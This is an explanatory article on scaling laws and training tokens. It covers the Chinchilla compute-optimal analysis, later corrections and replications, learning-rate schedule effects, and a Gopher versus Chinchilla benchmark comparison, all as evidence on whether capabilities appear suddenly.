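# Do more training tokens produce sudden capability gains in language models? The evidence from Chinchilla, LLaMA and later experiments

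## Training tokens, loss, and what a sudden gain would look like

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build one mainly by pre-training, in which they run a huge amount of text through the network in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. Models generally get better with more text, but researchers disagree about whether an ability such as adding numbers improves gradually or is missing for most of training and then appears almost at once.

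### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in their web corpus, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The number of training tokens, D, is how many tokens a model processes during pre-training, including repeats. For example, a run of 1.4 trillion tokens on the corpus that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used at the AI company DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* goes through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covers only about a fifth of the news articles. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count, N, measures the model's size.

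Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The reported loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

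Loss falls smoothly as training data increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor (about 0.94, for large models on a limited dataset). The Chinchilla formula in the next section is also smooth in D. A particular ability could still improve suddenly, because the loss is an average over every kind of token and only a few tokens depend on an ability such as arithmetic. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports single capabilities that rise sharply during training while the overall loss declines smoothly. Researchers measure particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. On a four-option multiple-choice benchmark, guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that scores around that level is "at chance".

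Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, an estimate from Kaplan and colleagues. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives the 6 for a single layer. As data moves forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network, using 2 more operations per parameter to calculate how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need, and another 2 to calculate how the loss changes with the parameter itself. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the estimate against an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10%.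 With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants twice the tokens has to halve the number of parameters.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which researchers can later test as they would a finished model. A seed is the random number that sets the starting values of the parameters and often the order of the data. Studies of checkpoints usually use the Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. Each training step processes 2.1 million tokens, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), and a full run is 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

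### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and developers rarely hold it constant. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate rises to a peak during a short warm-up and then falls along a half-wave, typically to a tenth of the peak by the last planned step. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) illustrates why the fall helps by comparing training to travel down a river valley with steep sides. A high rate moves the parameters quickly along the valley but keeps them bouncing between the walls, and a lower rate damps the bouncing. Some of a model's final quality therefore appears only when the rate comes down.

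This makes a mid-run checkpoint a poor substitute for a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Suppose a developer plans a cosine run of 400 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens, the learning rate is about 87% of its peak. If the developer had planned the same model for 100 billion tokens, the rate would have fallen to 10% of its peak by then, and the loss would usually be lower. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier work of Kaplan and colleagues. They pointed out that, with a schedule set for 130 billion tokens, the loss measured much earlier in the run is higher than the final loss of a model whose schedule ends at that point. They also trained models under schedules from 1 to 5 times as long as the run, and performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

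This error can mislead anyone looking for jumps. Early checkpoints look worse than they should, and this effect disappears as the run nears its planned end, so a curve drawn through the checkpoints of one cosine run tends to exaggerate late improvement.

The effect is easier to see under a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it during a short final phase called the cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared this schedule with the cosine schedule on a model of 210 million parameters. The final losses were almost identical, but under the constant rate the loss fell sharply as soon as the cooldown began. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, some benchmark scores also rose at that point, though others did not. A reader who saw only scores and token counts could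 mistake that rise for a sudden gain from the extra data. Developers sometimes also change the mix of text for the cooldown, which could itself cause a late rise in scores.

### Smooth gains, delayed rises and jumps

The table below holds invented scores, in percent, for three models on a four-option benchmark.

| Training tokens (billions) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
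| Smooth gain | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 | 68 |
| Delayed rise | 25 | 25 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 63 |
| Jump | 25 | 25 | 26 | 71 | 73 | 74 |

In the smooth gain, every doubling of the tokens adds 8 points, so the fourth score could have been guessed from the first three. A delayed rise stays at chance up to some point and then climbs gradually. Its first three scores give no sign of the climb, but the score of 38 leaves time to react before it reaches 63. A jump covers most of its range between two neighbouring measurements, here 45 of 49 points between 200 and 400 billion tokens. People call both the delayed rise and the jump "sudden", which causes much of the disagreement over sudden gains.

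The shape of a curve also depends on the scale of its axes. Researchers usually put tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. A score that starts at 25 and gains 3 points with every further 100 billion tokens would be 26.5, 28, 31, 37, 49 and 73 at the six token counts in the table. These points form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis they stay near chance at first and then rise steeply, with just over half of the total rise in the last interval. The smooth gain in the table, by contrast, is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary one it rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

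In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers the complaint about logarithmic axes in plots of model size. He considers a logarithmic axis the natural one because developers scale by multiples (Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). When he redrew one of the disputed plots on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. His reply is fair for that plot, but each case has to be checked separately, and it is safest to read the scores themselves together with the distance between them.

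The distance between measurements is a bigger problem than the choice of axis. If a researcher had tested the delayed rise only at 50, 200 and 1,600 billion tokens, the scores would have been 25, 26 and 63, which meets the definition of a jump. Any jump might turn out to be gradual when measured at closer intervals, so a claim of one means little unless it states the interval in which the jump happened. Wei grants that the improvement would probably look smooth with enough models in between, but argues that nobody could predict the rise from the flat stretch before it. On that account the gain is still unpredictable, but it may be only a delayed rise and not a jump.

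Published checkpoints vary widely in spacing. Pythia has 154 per run, closely spaced over the first 1,000 steps and then saved every 2.1 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint at 10 billion tokens and SmolLM3's checkpoints at intervals of about 94.4 billion. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters begin to answer better than chance around step 1,000, after some 2 billion tokens. Checkpoints 94 billion tokens apart could miss such a rise entirely.

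Small benchmarks also add noise. On 100 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will often score 4 points above or below 25%, so a small gain between two checkpoints may be luck.

Whether gains come suddenly matters because developers need to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and they can only write a test for an ability they suspect it might have. Smooth gains give warning, since the trend in smaller or earlier models points to what is coming. Wei notes that the abilities nobody foresaw include risks. A good forecast of the loss may not help much here. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that one could predict a model's loss precisely and still be unable to name the tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. A delayed rise is nearly as bad as a jump for a developer who tests only small models, but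 much less of a problem for one who tests checkpoints throughout the run.

### Three ways to vary the tokens

Testing the checkpoints of a single run takes the least compute of any way to study the effect of tokens. The model's size, architecture, tokenizer and seed stay the same, and measurements can be as frequent as the saved checkpoints. However, the learning rate changes along with D, with the consequences already described, and so does the text that the model has just processed, especially if the developer alters the mix partway. A single run also has only one seed. Van der Wal and colleagues tested how much the seed matters by training nine further runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with new seeds for the starting values and the data. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers,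 and both had spikes in their loss during training. A single run at that scale is therefore usually typical, but someone with only one run has no others to check it against.

Training one model size in separate runs, each with a different token total and a learning-rate schedule that ends at that total, comes closest to isolating the effect of tokens. In one part of their study, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters this way. They trained each size four times, with the largest token total 16 times the smallest. If the data mix and other settings stay the same, ideally with several seeds per total, a difference between two such runs is due to the number of training tokens.

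The drawback is the amount of training required. Separate runs of 100, 200, 400 and 800 billion tokens add up to 1,500 billion, against 800 billion for one long run with checkpoints. A constant learning rate reduces the total, because a researcher can start a cooldown from a saved copy and count each branch as a finished model. If cooldowns take up the last fifth of each run, the same four models need 940 billion tokens. The branches are not fully independent, since they share a seed and most of their history, and *Survey of Optimizers* adds that the best peak learning rate may depend on the planned total. Even so, researchers can seldom train models at more than a handful of totals. This design is the best way to tie a gain to tokens, but it leaves the widest gaps between measurements, so a study of exactly when a gain occurs has to use checkpoints.

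The remaining option is to compare different finished models, often from different developers. Their size, data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer can all differ at once, while the number of training tokens sometimes hardly varies. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, three of the largest models before 2022, have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, left out plots against dataset size because many model families use the same amount of data at every model size. Its evidence therefore concerns parameters and compute, and applies to tokens only by analogy. Token counts from different developers may also not be directly comparable, because tokenizers split text differently and a trillion tokens for one model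 can be more text than a trillion for another.

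## The Chinchilla scaling law

The first widely used advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens favoured large models. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later summarised this as 5.5 times more parameters but only 1.8 times more tokens for ten times the compute. (The original paper gives the round figures 5 and 2, and the exponents work out at 5.4 and 1.9.)

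The advice was based on the observation that a larger model needs fewer tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss. The most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss therefore seemed to be to train a very large model and stop long before its loss leveled off. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion tokens.

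Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not hold indefinitely. The number of tokens they recommended grows so slowly as compute increases that the loss they predicted from compute eventually drops below the loss they predicted for that amount of data. They estimated that the two predictions cross at around 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take about a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier.

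In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The difference from the 2020 recommendation grows quickly with scale. For a thousand times the compute, the 2020 exponents give 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while equal growth gives about 32 times as many of each. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the new estimate, and the scaling law now shares the model's name.

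### Three estimates from over 400 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

The first method uses the runs described in the previous section, four for each model size. The researchers smoothed each run's loss curve and plotted it against the compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. These points form the lower envelope of the curves. Plotting model size and tokens against compute on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line to each gives an exponent of 0.50 for both. All the chosen points came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished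 falling, so the envelope avoids most of the error of treating a mid-run checkpoint as a finished model.

For the second method, the researchers held compute fixed and varied model size. At each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, they trained a range of models, using fewer tokens for the larger ones to stay within the budget. Final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters to make good use of their tokens and the largest are trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the best size for that budget. A line through the nine best sizes gives exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. The same procedure gave 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code from GitHub.

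The researchers also compared the old and new recommendations at a budget of 10²¹ operations. The best model size for that budget is 4.68 billion parameters according to the 2020 law and 2.86 billion according to the envelope. They trained one model close to each size. The budget allows about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

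The third method fits one loss formula to the final results of the runs from both earlier methods. It gives exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, which is somewhat more in favour of tokens than the earlier results.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Parameters for 10× compute | Tokens for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
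| Fixed-compute profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |

### The formula and the best split

The formula expresses the final loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in ordinary text is not fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the measured losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of a few badly fitting runs. The paper's appendix gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

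The best split follows from a short calculation. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so once the budget C is fixed, the choice of N also determines D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term and increases the data term. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which means that the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and rearranging gives

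αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. In the published fit α is a little larger than β, so the size term shrinks faster as a model scales up, and more of any extra compute should go into tokens.

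The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a table of projections that Hoffmann and colleagues made with the envelope method. The table gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion for 67 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the table gives 3.7 trillion tokens, but the main text recommends over 4.2 trillion, which is close to the 4.3 trillion projected by the fixed-compute method. The table's figure, which is 21 tokens per parameter, is safer to use because the table states which method produced it. The fitted formula gives a much higher projection of 12 trillion tokens, or 69 per parameter.

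### Gopher and Chinchilla as a worked example

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher has 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, barely more than one per parameter. For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives these losses:

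| | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Going from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the size term by 0.031 because the model is four times smaller, but the additional text lowers the data term by 0.088, so the loss falls by 0.057. Because the loss is an average of logarithms, it can be converted to a geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token, which is 13.6% for Gopher and 14.4% for Chinchilla. The balance condition shows that, at Gopher's size and token count, 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

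The formula also gives the effect of extra tokens on the loss of a model of fixed size. Doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, a cut of about 18%. The percentage is the same whether a developer goes from 1 to 2 billion tokens or from 1 to 2 trillion. The absolute gain shrinks with each doubling because the data term is already smaller.

### An error in the third method

The three methods have similar exponents, but their results for the largest models differ widely. Two give about 20 tokens per parameter, and the third, a fitted formula, gives more than three times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to a slight curve in the data. They had assumed that the best model size follows an exact power law, but it seemed to grow more slowly than that at high compute, and the fitted formula gave more weight to the high-compute runs.

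*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler explanation. The team, at the research institute Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs and got constants that differed from the published ones by far more than chance could explain.

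Two mistakes account for this. First, the published paper rounds β to 0.28, while its source files give 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the runs when they should have added them up. This put the target on the wrong scale for the program that searched for the best constants, so it stopped before it reached them. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

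The early stop also explains why the original results showed so little uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random subsets of the runs, and the exponent for parameters stayed between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own standard error for the exponent is about 0.02.

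The next table shows what each set of constants implies. The last three rows apply the split formula to a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the Chinchilla paper's figure for Gopher.

| | Published | Unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
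| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Cut in the data term per doubling of tokens | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Best number of parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

The refit gives almost exactly Chinchilla's actual size and token count. With the error corrected, the exponent for parameters becomes 0.51, and the third method's results agree with those of the other two.

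The refit gives nearly the same predicted losses as the published constants, but the floor E makes up more of each one. Training Chinchilla on unlimited new text would lower its loss by another 0.16 under the published constants, but by only 0.075 under the refit. Estimates of how much a model would gain from far more tokens are therefore about twice as large with the published constants as with the refit.

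The refit also has weaknesses. It uses a little over half of the original runs, with losses read from colours, and leaves out five runs that the formula fits badly. When Besiroglu and colleagues put those five back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly determine B. However, the recommended ratio only moved to about 26 tokens per parameter. Errors in B and β largely offset each other, so the ratio is much more certain than the individual constants.

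### Why the 2020 exponents were different

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the earlier study's single long learning-rate schedule was a main reason for the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50. Two 2024 studies tested this explanation and both found that the schedule has little effect on the exponents.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how parameters were counted. A language model contains an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because their results followed a cleaner trend without it. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's. Pearce and Song estimated that it makes up half of a model with 20 million total parameters. Many models in the 2020 study were that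 small or smaller, so the omission distorted the small sizes much more than the large ones and changed the slope of the line.

To check that this was enough, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. They then counted parameters and compute without the embedding table. The exponent for parameters was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refit, although the formula behind the curves has an exponent of about 0.5. They got similar results from real training runs with five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, where the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49.

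Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more expensive route. Across more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, they recreated the 2020 setup and then corrected one thing at a time. The exponents for parameters on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, were as follows:

| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
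|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching a cosine schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate, with batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In many models it shares its weights with the embedding table, so this first correction overlaps with the one Pearce and Song made. The learning-rate warm-up in the 2020 study lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the optimal total for the smallest models. They had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warm-up. This made the best number of tokens look too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets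 increased.

Hoffmann and colleagues had expected matching the learning-rate schedule to each run to be the correction that mattered most, but it changed the exponent by only 0.03. In the last row, the exponent is 0.497 with a learning rate that never falls after the warm-up. A falling rate still gives a lower loss, but it hardly changes which model size is best.

The two studies weigh the causes differently, partly because they set out to explain different numbers. The raw exponent in the 2020 paper was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues corrected this to 0.73 to account for the inefficiency of training nearly all of their models with the same batch size. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 almost entirely by how parameters were counted. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, so they needed a longer list of causes. They could also reproduce the corrected figure, with an exponent of 0.717, by tuning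 the batch size and leaving the other two mistakes in place. Both studies arrive at the Chinchilla exponents using models far smaller than Chinchilla.

### How reliable the 20-to-1 rule is

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts by recalculating the sizes of 50 of its models from their published dimensions. None of the results matched the stated sizes. The difference averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. A slightly different formula reproduced 44 of the 50 stated sizes. They repeated the fit with the stated sizes and with the results of each formula, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three cases.

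They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would break the result. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponents unchanged, because the constant A absorbs the change. The best ratio shifted but stayed constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number from every count had a larger effect. Subtracting 40 million parameters nearly wipes out the smallest model, which has 42 million, but makes no noticeable difference to one with 16 billion. As the adjustment went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out the embedding table, as the 2020 study did, is a similar mistake. Understating the counts of large models while overstating those of small ones, or the reverse, also made the ratio vary with the budget. Random errors mainly made the estimates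 less certain.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on the rule. That is reasonable with respect to errors in the parameter counts, but the study reran an existing analysis and trained no models to test the rule. The 900 runs by Porian and colleagues are stronger evidence because they are new experiments on different data. After all the corrections, their best ratio was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, thousands of times larger than those they tested, their law gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

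Other groups have reported different values, and nobody has settled the differences. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for parameters on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek argues that cleaner text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues suspect instead that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to go through this fairly small dataset more than once. They also mention a study of the MiniCPM models that recommends far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla had.

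The uncertainty also increases with scale. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. Increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion has held up well in the range tested so far, where about 20 tokens per parameter is a good approximation. That ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a given training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model, so developers such as Meta, with LLaMA, have had good reason to train on more tokens per parameter.

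### What the law implies about sudden gains

The formula cannot produce a jump. The data term is a power of D, and with any positive values of B and β it declines smoothly, by a smaller amount with every doubling. The predicted losses for a model with 70 billion parameters show the pattern:

| Training tokens | 175 billion | 350 billion | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
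| Published constants | 2.066 | 2.014 | 1.972 | 1.937 | 1.908 |
| Refit | 2.060 | 2.024 | 1.996 | 1.974 | 1.957 |

The researchers assumed this smoothness when they chose the formula, before fitting it. If the loss did drop abruptly at some number of tokens, the fitted curve would still be smooth. The evidence has to come from how closely the actual runs follow the curve. Most follow it closely, and in the refit the errors cluster tightly around zero. The exceptions are the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and nobody has explained why. Apart from these runs, average loss seems to change gradually from one finished model to the next.

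The Chinchilla law barely covers the start of training. The shortest runs in the Chinchilla study used about 5 billion tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found that their own formula for training curves breaks down very early in a run. The small Pythia models begin to beat chance on benchmarks after about 2 billion tokens. A sudden change at that stage would therefore not contradict the Chinchilla law.

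A sudden gain in one ability would barely change the average loss, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, such as adding two numbers, and that a model's probability for the right answer on those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them drops from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045, the same amount as if the skill had improved gradually over the same period. Doubling the tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model from 700 billion to 1.4 trillion lowers its loss by 0.022 to 0.035, depending on the constants, so the new skill would account for about 1 or 2% of that change. Its effect would also be about a twentieth of 0.01, the precision of the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered.

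Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, warning that steady improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth overall without revealing the particular inventions behind it. The later replications did not test the idea. Porian and colleagues note that scaling laws of this kind concern only the pre-training loss. Most of the abilities researchers test by prompting do not appear in models as small as theirs, the largest of which had 901 million parameters.

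## Chinchilla against Gopher: equal compute, more tokens

Average loss can hide a sudden change in one skill, so benchmark scores are better for detecting such changes. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on 150 tasks, nearly all of which DeepMind had already used to test Gopher.

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on 4.7 times as many tokens. By the 6ND estimate, its training used about 17% more compute. That difference is small compared with the changes in parameters and tokens, and the Chinchilla paper treats the two compute budgets as equal.

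Most of the tests are multiple choice. The prompt usually begins with a few solved examples, often five, and the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure for Gopher and five smaller models in the same family, and Hoffmann and colleagues kept it.

### The main results

MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school geography to professional law. BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks from many researchers, and DeepMind used 62 multiple-choice ones. RACE tests reading comprehension with school exams. In Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model has to write out facts from memory ("closed-book") instead of choosing from a list. The last four rows are tests of common sense.

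| Benchmark | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| BIG-bench | 54.4 | 65.1 | 10.7 |
| RACE, middle school | 75.1 | 86.8 | 11.7 |
| RACE, high school | 71.6 | 82.3 | 10.7 |
| TruthfulQA, 10 examples | 43.7 | 66.7 | 23.0 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| TriviaQA (filtered), 64 examples | 57.2 | 64.6 | 7.4 |
| Winogrande | 70.1 | 74.9 | 4.8 |
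| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 80.8 | 1.6 |
| SIQA | 50.6 | 51.3 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives 67.5% for MMLU.) The largest gain in the table is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Earlier work had found that larger models often did worse on it.

Chinchilla's gains on common sense benchmarks are small. Rae and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they increased model size, and attributed it to the smaller models' strong scores, which left less room to improve. That may partly explain the small gains on PIQA and HellaSwag, but it doesn't explain the one on SIQA, which is about social situations. Both models score about 51% there, while the best model trained specifically for the task reaches 83%.

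### How uneven the gains were

The difference between Chinchilla's score and Gopher's varies widely around the averages. The next table counts subjects and tasks by that difference, using the task-by-task results in the paper's appendix.

| Change from Gopher to Chinchilla | MMLU subjects | BIG-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 4 | 4 |
| No change | 2 | 0 |
| Rose by less than 5 points | 11 | 17 |
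| Rose by 5 to 10 points | 23 | 10 |
| Rose by 10 to 20 points | 17 | 22 |
| Rose by more than 20 points | 0 | 9 |

Chinchilla's largest gains over Gopher on MMLU were in human sexuality (19 points), conceptual physics (18) and anatomy (14). It did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic, by 2 to 5 points. These drops may well be due to chance. The college mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 questions, so the drop from 37% to 32% is probably a difference of five answers.

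Results on BIG-bench varied more. The table below lists the nine tasks on which Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 20 points, followed by the four on which it scored lower. The second column gives the range of scores for the five smaller Gopher models, with 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

| BIG-bench task | Smaller Gopher models (%) | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 12–26 | 32.5 | 70.9 |
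| Metaphor boolean | 47–61 | 59.3 | 93.1 |
| Identify odd metaphor | 14–25 | 38.6 | 68.8 |
| Logical sequence | 21–33 | 36.4 | 64.1 |
| GRE reading comprehension | 18–50 | 27.3 | 53.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 32–39 | 50.5 | 75.6 |
| English proverbs | 21–39 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| Analogical similarity | 11–15 | 17.2 | 38.1 |
| Understanding fables | 17–22 | 39.6 | 60.3 |
| Dark humor detection | 48–60 | 83.1 | 66.2 |
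| Crash blossom | 48–55 | 63.6 | 47.6 |
| Mathematical induction | 52–61 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Logical args | 5–23 | 59.1 | 56.2 |

Some of these changes are weak evidence about the models, because the tests have very few questions. Chinchilla's 26-point gain on GRE reading comprehension only brings it to about the level of the Gopher model with 7.1 billion parameters, which scored 50%. All the Gopher scores on that task and on logical args are multiples of 1/22, so DeepMind apparently used 22 questions for each. Chinchilla's 56.2% on logical args is impossible with 22 questions but matches 18 right answers out of 32. The two models therefore seem to have answered different sets of questions, although the paper describes the evaluation as the same.

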